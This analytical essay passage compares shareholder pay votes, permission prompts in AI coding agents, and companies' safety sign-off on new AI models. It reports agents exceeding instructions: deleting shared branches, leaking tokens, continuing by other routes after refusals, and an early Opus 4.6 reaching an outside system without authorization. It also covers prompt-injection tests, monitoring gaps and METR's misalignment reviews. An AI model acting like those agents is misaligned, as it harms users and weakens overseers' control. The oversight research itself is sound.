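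A fund that follows its proxy adviser may also have read the proposal. Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2026), in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, used Glass Lewis records that show whether a fund submitted each ballot by hand or let the system submit the recommended votes automatically. They treat a ballot submitted by hand as a sign of attention. Funds that received only the standard advice departed from it more often on such ballots, which supports that interpretation. The same fund was substantially more likely to vote by hand if the meeting included a fight for board seats or if a proxy adviser opposed management.

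A warning from an adviser can therefore lower support in two ways. Some funds copy the recommendation, while others examine the proposal because of the warning and then decide against it. The 25-point drop that Malenko and Shen found includes both effects.

Far fewer funds examine a proposal when no adviser objects to it, so the approval rate depends heavily on what the advisers have noticed. In *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress*, Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz describe a technology company that gave its chief executive an award worth more than 100 times annual pay. The company received a negative recommendation, and about 60 percent of votes supported its pay plan. The following year it gave another executive an award of nearly 30 times annual pay. Nobody raised concerns, and more than 90 percent of votes were in favour. Shareholders may have thought the second award was justified because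 it rewarded work on a major acquisition, but the result would have been much the same if few of them had examined it.

A fund may also depart from an adviser's standard advice without anyone reading the proposal, because its votes can be cast automatically under rules it devised earlier. About 80 percent of the funds in Hu and colleagues' data gave Glass Lewis their own voting rules and received custom recommendations based on them. These recommendations differed from the standard advice on more than a fifth of ballots. On environmental, social and governance proposals, automatic votes by these funds could differ from the standard advice as much as half the time.

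Whether advisers are losing influence is disputed. Jones and colleagues measure influence as the difference in support between pay plans that ISS backs and those it opposes. In the Russell 3000, that difference fell from 27.7 percentage points in 2021 to 19.8 in 2026. ISS has also opposed many more plans to issue shares to employees, yet in most years only two or three of these fail. *Proxy Season Early Review* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the share of shareholders' environmental, social and governance proposals backed by ISS rose by 14 percent from 2025, and the share backed by Glass Lewis rose by 11 percent, while average shareholder support rose by only 3 percent. If investors simply followed the advice, votes should have changed more when the advice did.

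The consultancy Teneo concludes in *Staying Alive* that ISS's influence has not waned. On issues where ISS became more selective in 2026, such as pay, shareholders opposed its remaining targets more strongly than the year before. That could also be because ISS dropped its weaker objections and kept those that shareholders shared. The question will become harder to study from 2027, when Glass Lewis replaces its standard recommendations with advice based on each client's preferences.

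### Whether losing a vote changes anything

Executives keep their pay even if every shareholder votes against it. Shareholders of Warner Bros. Discovery rejected Zaslav's $51.9 million package for 2024. His pay for 2025 rose to $165 million, mostly because of $110 million in share options. Shareholders rejected that too in June 2026, with just under 16 percent in favour (TheWrap). The merger with Paramount closed on 6 October. Manfredi (2026), in *David Zaslav Scores $606 Million Payout From Paramount-Warner Bros. Merger*, reports that Zaslav received $606 million, including options worth $381.7 million. That total includes shares he already held as well as awards, according to The A.V. Club's *David Zaslav pockets $606 million as he bids buh-bye to Warner Bros* (2026), so it can't be compared directly with the $887 million that shareholders had rejected.

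Malenko and Shen cite research by Ferri and Maber showing that about 80 percent of British companies that faced substantial shareholder opposition removed controversial pay practices, and another study that found similar behaviour in the United States. Opposition above 20 percent counts as substantial, so a company may change a pay plan that shareholders have approved by a wide margin. The percentages in favour are therefore more informative than the number of failed votes.

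Companies also change how they deal with investors. ISS reviews a company's efforts to consult shareholders if support for its pay plan falls below a threshold. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* compares companies with results close to that threshold. Those that fell below it soon began consulting shareholders more, and the increase lasted. The effect was stronger where directors were more likely to lose ISS's support at the next election, which suggests that directors were partly protecting their seats.

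The threat to those seats is small, however. Jones and colleagues found that pay committee chairs lost only about four percentage points of support in the year after a failed pay vote, and 56 percent of them still received at least 90 percent. Saffari reports that 12 percent of companies that failed a pay vote in 2025 attracted an activist investor in 2026, versus about 5 percent of companies generally. But Tonello counted only 25 failed votes in the first half of 2025, so the 12 percent may represent only about three companies.

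In China, a director who votes against a proposal can harm the company even if the proposal passes. Jiang and colleagues found that share prices fell by 2 to 2.6 percent on average around the announcement of a dissenting vote, and by 3 percent or more at companies owned mainly by small investors. Banks lent these companies less afterwards, and dissent almost always led to an investigation by the regulator. A manager who expects these consequences has good reason to drop or revise a proposal before the vote, even if the board would have passed it. The consequences may also partly explain why dissent is rare in China.

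The consequences of losing a vote may also help to explain why golden parachutes fail so much more often than annual pay plans. A board that proposes an unpopular pay plan will face the same shareholders again next year. The board of a company about to be acquired usually won't, so it has less reason to cut the payout to a level that shareholders would accept. Parachutes would then fail more often even if shareholders judged both kinds of proposal equally strictly. This can't account for the rise in failures since 2024, because the boards of takeover targets had no more to fear from losing before then. Saffari attributes the rise to investors' resistance to outsized payouts and to companies paying their executives' taxes on them.

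## Permission prompts in an AI coding tool

A coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks on a user's computer. Given a goal, such as fixing a bug, it reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results, often over dozens of steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The company that developed the model has already approved it for release, but the user may still have to approve individual steps.

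With manual approval, Claude Code needs the user's permission to run a command or change a file, but not to read or search files. Codex can edit files and run commands within a folder the user has chosen, but needs permission to go further, for example to connect to the internet. The user can approve the action once or allow that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*.

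Agents trying to help sometimes go further than the user intended. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives examples from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database.

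### Commands and plans

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 percent. Both rates cover only the prompts that users answered, not commands they had allowed in advance. By June, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

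The approval rate rose by four points, even though it should fall if users write rules for the commands they trust, because the remaining prompts should deserve more thought. Anthropic does not explain the rise, which could reflect better agents, users growing tired of the prompts or a different sample.

The same users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's plans, which describe the work it proposes to do. Like the shareholders who backed a merger but voted down the payout that came with it, these users evidently don't approve everything they are shown. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39 percent doesn't measure how well users spot danger.

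Plans are also easier to judge than commands, because they are written in ordinary English and a developer may see only a few in a day, compared with dozens or hundreds of commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and links 105 of them to the way users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. The paper points out that a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A surveillance judge has the same difficulty when the defect in a request doesn't appear in the application.

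### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic ran a seeded test to measure how often people catch a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

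Only 143 testers refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6 percent. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check it offers in place of manual approval, and the check blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent.

The undercover test of ethics boards used the same method on three reviewers. With more than a thousand reviewers, chance would rarely move the result by more than about two percentage points.

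The study was also a duplicate review, because a tester and the automated check both judged each command. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
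| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Simon Willison, a software developer, noted on his blog that the check would still have let 11 percent of the commands through. The testers refused only 5 percent of those commands, compared with 15 percent of the ones the check caught, so using the check and the testers together would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers had no codebase of their own at stake, so some may have approved a command they would have refused on their employer's servers. But people who know someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. The danger was plain from the text of the command, and a danger hidden inside a script would presumably have been harder to catch.

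Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result doesn't show whether a few people are always careful or many are careful occasionally. If a few are always careful, an employer could assign them to risky work.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent may not be entirely due to fatigue. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, people who click quickly may have been more likely to see the command only after 50 prompts. Still, older research makes a real decline plausible. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of that research, describes an experiment in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to two within three exposures.

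A more serious gap is that there is no false refusal rate for the testers. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent in this test, despite being useless. In March, Anthropic had found that the automated check wrongly refused 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions by its employees' agents. In the same evaluation, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Real use provides a rough limit on the rate for people. If users refuse 3 percent of all prompts and most prompts are harmless, they can't be wrongly refusing much more than 3 percent of the harmless ones.

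Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers from 14 August. The company designed the test and had a commercial interest in the result, since customers get more work from an agent that doesn't stop to ask. A modest bias could not explain a gap of 800 to 6. The 13.6 percent figure is less certain and could be quite different for developers working on their own projects.

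### Independent experiments

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both error rates in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows about the earlier step can see the problem.

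The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 s |
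| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 76% | 14% | 33 s |

More information helped people catch unsafe requests but also led them to refuse some additional safe ones. It is uncertain whether the last design is better than the plain log, because a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in groups this small. All four groups decided much faster than Utah judges typically do on a search warrant.

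In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them. The 34 people who had to decide whether to allow each action refused 60 percent of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones.

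That detection rate depends on what counts as a bad request. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. If the phone call is excluded, they refused 68 percent of the bad requests.

Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of the unnecessary actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-setting group saw prompts only where its own rules called for them. Still, it does not support the idea that people become more careful simply because they see fewer prompts. Participants in every group reported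 a high level of control.

Detection rates of 45 and 60 percent are far above the 13.6 percent in Anthropic's test, probably partly because bad requests made up half the requests in the first experiment and more than a third in the second. People who keep seeing bad requests have a reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command per session. Real users are probably more like the testers. Even with the shortest prompt, Hossain's volunteers approved only about 92 percent of harmless requests, while Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests overall.

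Developers describe their own habits more favourably. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, so the detection rate may be higher for these requests. But these are self-reports, and nobody checked whether the people who said they read carefully caught more.

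### How many prompts could be dangerous?

A detection rate makes it possible to work back from the approval rate to the share of prompts that are dangerous. With 3 percent refusals and a detection rate of 13.6 percent, the earlier formula becomes

q = (0.03 − f) / (0.136 − f)

If the false refusal rate f is 3 percent, the share of prompts that are dangerous, q, is zero. If f is 2 percent, q is about 9 percent. If f is zero, q is 0.03/0.136, or about 22 percent. The 97 percent approval rate is compatible with anything from no dangerous prompts to more than one in five. In the worst case, users would approve 19 dangerous commands in every 100 prompts.

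A fifth is the upper limit on the share of Claude Code's prompts that are dangerous, and nobody has suggested that the true share is that high. The range is wide because a reviewer who catches few dangerous prompts provides little evidence of how many get through. The upper limit would fall to about 7 percent at the 45 percent detection rate in Hossain's experiment, and rise to 60 percent at the 5 percent rate that Anthropic found late in a session.

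A better reviewer gives a much narrower range for the share of requests that were bad, even with a higher approval rate. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated reviewer that OpenAI built for Codex. In a sample of OpenAI's internal use, it approved 99.1 percent of agents' requests to go beyond their normal limits. In a separate test, it refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped what the user wanted. If it detects real cases equally well, at most 1 percent (0.009/0.903) of the requests in the sample were bad.

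Real cases may be harder than artificial ones, and OpenAI's staff may use agents differently from the public. But if 1 percent of Claude Code's prompts are also dangerous, 100 of every 10,000 would be dangerous, and users who catch 13.6 percent would refuse about 14 of them. Users refuse 300 of every 10,000 prompts, so the other 286 refusals would fall on harmless commands. Some of those would be mistakes, and others would come from users who wanted the agent to do something else.

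### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real-world sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic reported that 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. It also reported a lower rate with the automated check at every level of severity.

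This comparison is observational, because users chose how to run their sessions. Anthropic advises users to review an agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes can do serious harm, and the figures will make manual approval look worse than it is.

The figures also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose 63 sessions end in serious harm under each arrangement, but the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones. The shares would then be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the number of seriously harmful sessions was the same. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report serious harm as a share of all sessions, for similar kinds of work. The result is consistent with the seeded test but adds only modest support to it.

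### Why refusal does not deter an agent

In the earlier formula, C, the penalty for a refusal, and k, the effort of applying, deter an applicant from making a bad request. Unlike a government lawyer before the surveillance court, a coding agent has no career or reputation to protect, and asking takes it almost no effort. If both C and k are treated as zero, a bad request is worth making unless the reviewer catches every bad one.

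Raising the detection rate from 13.6 to 89 percent would stop many more dangerous commands, but it would not make such an agent propose fewer of them. If the requests that reach the user are mostly harmless, the agent's training or another check must be filtering out dangerous ones.

A refused agent can also look for another way to reach its goal, which is often what the user wants. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 720 needed review. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent then found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

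Sometimes a user who refuses a command also means to rule out its goal. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on. The developer couldn't tell whether the agent's new approach respected the intended limits. The researchers suggest that tools should let users either refuse one action or forbid a whole approach. Forbidding the approach would raise the cost of refusal in the formula, because the agent would lose its other routes to the same result.

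Both companies already limit repeated attempts. In Claude Code, the user has to approve actions manually after the automated check blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. This discourages repeated attempts more than first ones. It also returns the decision to the kind of reviewer who missed most of the dangerous commands in the seeded test, although someone who has just seen three blocked actions has good reason to pay attention.

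Even a costly refusal would not prevent honest mistakes, such as an agent cancelling a colleague's job because its name resembles the user's.

Training can make a large difference when nobody reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against instructions an attacker had planted in material the agents read, such as a web page telling the agent to leak private data. The test covered 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded in 19 percent of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in an average of 0.09 percent against Anthropic's latest models.

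No reviewer was present in either case, so the gap must come from the models and the software around them. Anthropic paid for the test and its own products did best, which is a reason for some caution. The test also did not cover agents that overstep because they are too eager to help. But it shows that two users who approve everything could face very different risks, depending on which agent they use.

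### How much agent-written code people accept

People are much more selective about the code an agent writes than about the commands it runs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to record their work. Only 59 percent of the agents' code survived into a commit, a saved version of the project. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. These developers volunteered early and may not be typical, but they were far more critical than a 97 percent approval rate would suggest.

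Many projects have a more formal review, in which a contributor submits a pull request (a set of proposed changes) and maintainers decide whether to merge it. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) all report acceptance rates well below 97 percent.

| Study | GitHub Copilot | OpenAI Codex | Human authors |
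|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* | 55% | – | 83% |
| *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* | 45% | 83% | – |
| *Comparing AI Coding Agents* | 68% | 78% | – |

Copilot's rate ranges from 45 to 68 percent, probably because the studies selected or counted pull requests differently. Rates also vary with the kind of work. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, maintainers accepted 84 percent of routine chores but 55 percent of changes meant to make a program faster. Agents may be better at chores, or maintainers may check chores less strictly.

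A fairer comparison is between the pull requests that maintainers receive from AI agents and those they receive from people. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that someone other than the author approved 35 percent of agents' pull requests and 53 percent of people's. Once approved, both kinds were equally likely to be merged. Maintainers therefore seem either to treat agents' work more sceptically or to receive worse work from agents.

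A pull request can be rejected without a reviewer finding a fault. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the request, from duplicates, or from failed builds and tests. Acceptance doesn't prove that a person read the code. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84 percent of agents' pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, though maintainers may have read some of these without leaving a comment. An automated review can also look like a person's. In one project that *Merged, Not Measured* examined, an automated review posted from a maintainer's account was the only outside comment on 162 of 283 agent pull requests.

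Some accepted code changes during review, as many surveillance applications do. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests written with Claude Code and found that 45 percent of the merged ones had needed further changes.

Even programmers who pay close attention to the code leave many errors unfixed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests did not reveal. The programmers found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

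A visible failure made the programmers more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between, though these numbers are small. They fixed 28 percent of the defects in the first half of the study and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers had shown them their earlier results. Practice may account for part of the improvement, but neither Utah's judges nor most users of coding agents routinely get this kind of feedback.

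Users can reasonably approve commands quickly if they check the finished code and can undo whatever the commands did. In Salerno's survey, 74 percent of respondents said they manually reviewed the agent's changes. Later review does not help if a command has already deleted the only copy of a file or sent a password to a public website. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing the output does not reliably catch their errors.

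Later review may also weaken as agents do more of the work. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users kept 65 percent of the agent's code when it wrote almost everything, and 56 percent when they shared the writing. But an automatic scanner found about three times as many new security flaws per line in the sessions where the agent wrote almost everything.

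## Human sign-off on new AI models

Before anyone can use a coding agent, the company that built the underlying model has to decide that the model is safe enough to release. The leading companies make this decision under safety frameworks they wrote themselves. A framework specifies which dangerous abilities the company tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and who decides how to respond to the results. Anthropic was the first to publish one, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI policy research centre GovAI.

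### Who approves a model

Anthropic's internal experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models the company has released and any internal model that poses much greater risks than those in earlier reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the report is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust need to approve the report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

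Risk Reports don't coincide with launches. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it publishes a separate risk analysis. The rule is looser for models that only employees use. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after concluding that such a model poses much greater risks, so staff may have used it for weeks before outsiders hear of it. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company made the decision.

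Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders makes recommendations that the company's leadership can accept or reject. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The decision draws on a report about the model's capabilities and another about its safeguards. A model with a "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before release, while one with a "Critical" capability must also have them during development. A committee of the board has overseen major releases since 2024, according to OpenAI (2025).

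Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, a company governance body must find its safety case adequate before general release. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

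The standard for approval can also change. GovAI notes that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead over its competitors. It issued four more versions by July. Some of the changes strengthened oversight, such as letting the trust demand an outside review. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who rule on models, also propose changes to the policy, so they can ask the board to approve a different standard.

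### A tally of decisions

No company publishes a list of its approval decisions. Outsiders can compile a partial list from launches and announcements, counting models released together as one launch.

| Outcome in 2025 and 2026 | Public examples |
|---|---|
| General release, Anthropic | Nine launches: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 with Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 5, Fable 5.2 |
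| General release, OpenAI | Eight launches: GPT-4.5, o3 with o4-mini, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra with Sol |
| General release, Google | Three launches: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 4 |
| Delay | gpt-oss, which OpenAI postponed in July 2025 for more safety tests and released in August |
| Restricted release | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organizations in April 2026 |
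| Internal use only | Anthropic's "Model 2", as of July 2026 |
| Slower training | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 |
| Outright refusal | None announced |

The decision on Mythos came closest to a refusal. By March 2026 Anthropic had found that the model could hack at the level of a nation state, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). It responded with Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. In a list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes the delay of Mythos among safety measures that cost the company money. The companies approved the other 20 of the 21 launches for general release, so their approval rate is 95 percent if the restricted launch of Mythos counts as a refusal and 100 percent if it counts as an approval.

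According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), two companies reported slowing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. They did so after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems or otherwise exceeded their instructions. Nobody had submitted a finished model for release at that stage, so a count of launches doesn't include these decisions to slow training.

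It also leaves out any model that a company abandoned, or retrained after a bad test result and later released in a safer form. OpenAI doesn't publish how often its advisory group asks for more testing or how often the leadership overrules it. Decisions to begin a training run or to let employees use a new model mostly stay private. The surveillance court's figures had the same gap before 2015, when the official count covered only final applications.

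The applicant and the judge also belong to the same company, whereas even an ethics board paid by the researchers it reviews is a separate organization. By refusing, the company would lose sales and perhaps its place among the leaders. Anthropic has some internal checks on this conflict of interest. It promises to show the unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, but that review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

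### What 20 approvals can show

Even a complete and honest record of 20 approvals would be too short to reveal much. If a company refuses a share r of models on average, and its decisions are independent, the chance of no refusals in n decisions is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest refusal rate that is still plausible, by the usual 95 percent standard, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

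For 20 decisions, the limit r is about 14 percent, so approvers who would turn down one model in seven could have approved all 20 general releases in the table. The limit is 28 percent for Anthropic's nine launches and 63 percent for Google's three. For the surveillance court's 250 final applications in 2025, none of which were refused, it is 1.2 percent. The limits for AI companies should be even higher, because the same few people judge successive versions of similar models, so their decisions are not independent.

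The record is no better at separating careful approvers from rubber stamps. Suppose that each model has a 5 percent chance of being unacceptable. A rubber stamp will approve all 20. A company that catches half of the unacceptable models, and never refuses a good one, will approve all 20 about 60 percent of the time. A company that catches every unacceptable model will still approve all 20 about 36 percent of the time, because that is how often none of them will be unacceptable. A spotless record is therefore only about three times as likely from a rubber stamp as from a perfect reviewer. It would take about 58 approvals in a row to make a perfect reviewer implausible by the same 95 percent standard. At four or five launches a year, Anthropic or OpenAI would need more than a decade to reach that number.

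### Outside reviews after approval

The closest thing to an audit after approval is a series of reviews by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The practice began with a pilot in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from Anthropic's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published their assessment with an internal review and a review by METR.

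METR has since reviewed parts of two Risk Reports. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The other concerns models that can automate research, including AI research.

| METR's review | Subject | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
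| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | Tended to agree, but found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed a warning threshold |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their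 own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If the models were safe mainly because they couldn't do enough harm, they would have been just as safe if the chief executive had signed the report without reading it. METR's verdict, like any clean audit, is therefore little evidence that Anthropic would have caught an unacceptable model. Limited capability may also not keep models safe for long. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents can already recreate complex programs that would take people weeks to write.

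The earlier review raised a similar problem. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff on how they used Claude Opus 4.6 and cited the results as evidence that the model could not automate research. METR (2026) criticized the survey's small sample and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the work.

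By November, METR was less sure that Anthropic's models were still below the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. In February, Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 fell below an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling out that the model had reached it required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

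METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all three reviews, an approval rate of 100 percent that would by itself make METR look like a rubber stamp. Its published reasons show that it examined the evidence and found faults, much as the surveillance court's modifications show that the court did.

Anthropic's later findings show that its approvers sometimes lacked important facts. A gap in the company's classifiers, the filters meant to stop people from misusing its models, went unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other problems the company disclosed in August, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour.

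In another case, the approvers lacked information about a specific model, Opus 4.6. In January 2026 an early version of it gained unauthorized access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The company approved and released Opus 4.6 in February and discovered the incident only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and that staff came across the relevant files while collecting material for METR. Knowing about the incident might not have changed the February decision, but the approvers could not consider it, just as a judge cannot consider a fact left out of an application.

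These reviews all concern one company. The broadest outside assessment so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. It assessed the companies' general exposure to the risk of agents escaping their control, so it can't show whether any particular release decision was sound.

### Assessors inside the companies

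In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company laptops, offices and internal tools. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

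Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. Dmytro Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, not only information in the categories it had just announced. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing.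 But readers then have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that METR says has several plausible interpretations.

In November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

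*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared building that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has less authority than a bank examiner, since a bank can't send its regulator away.

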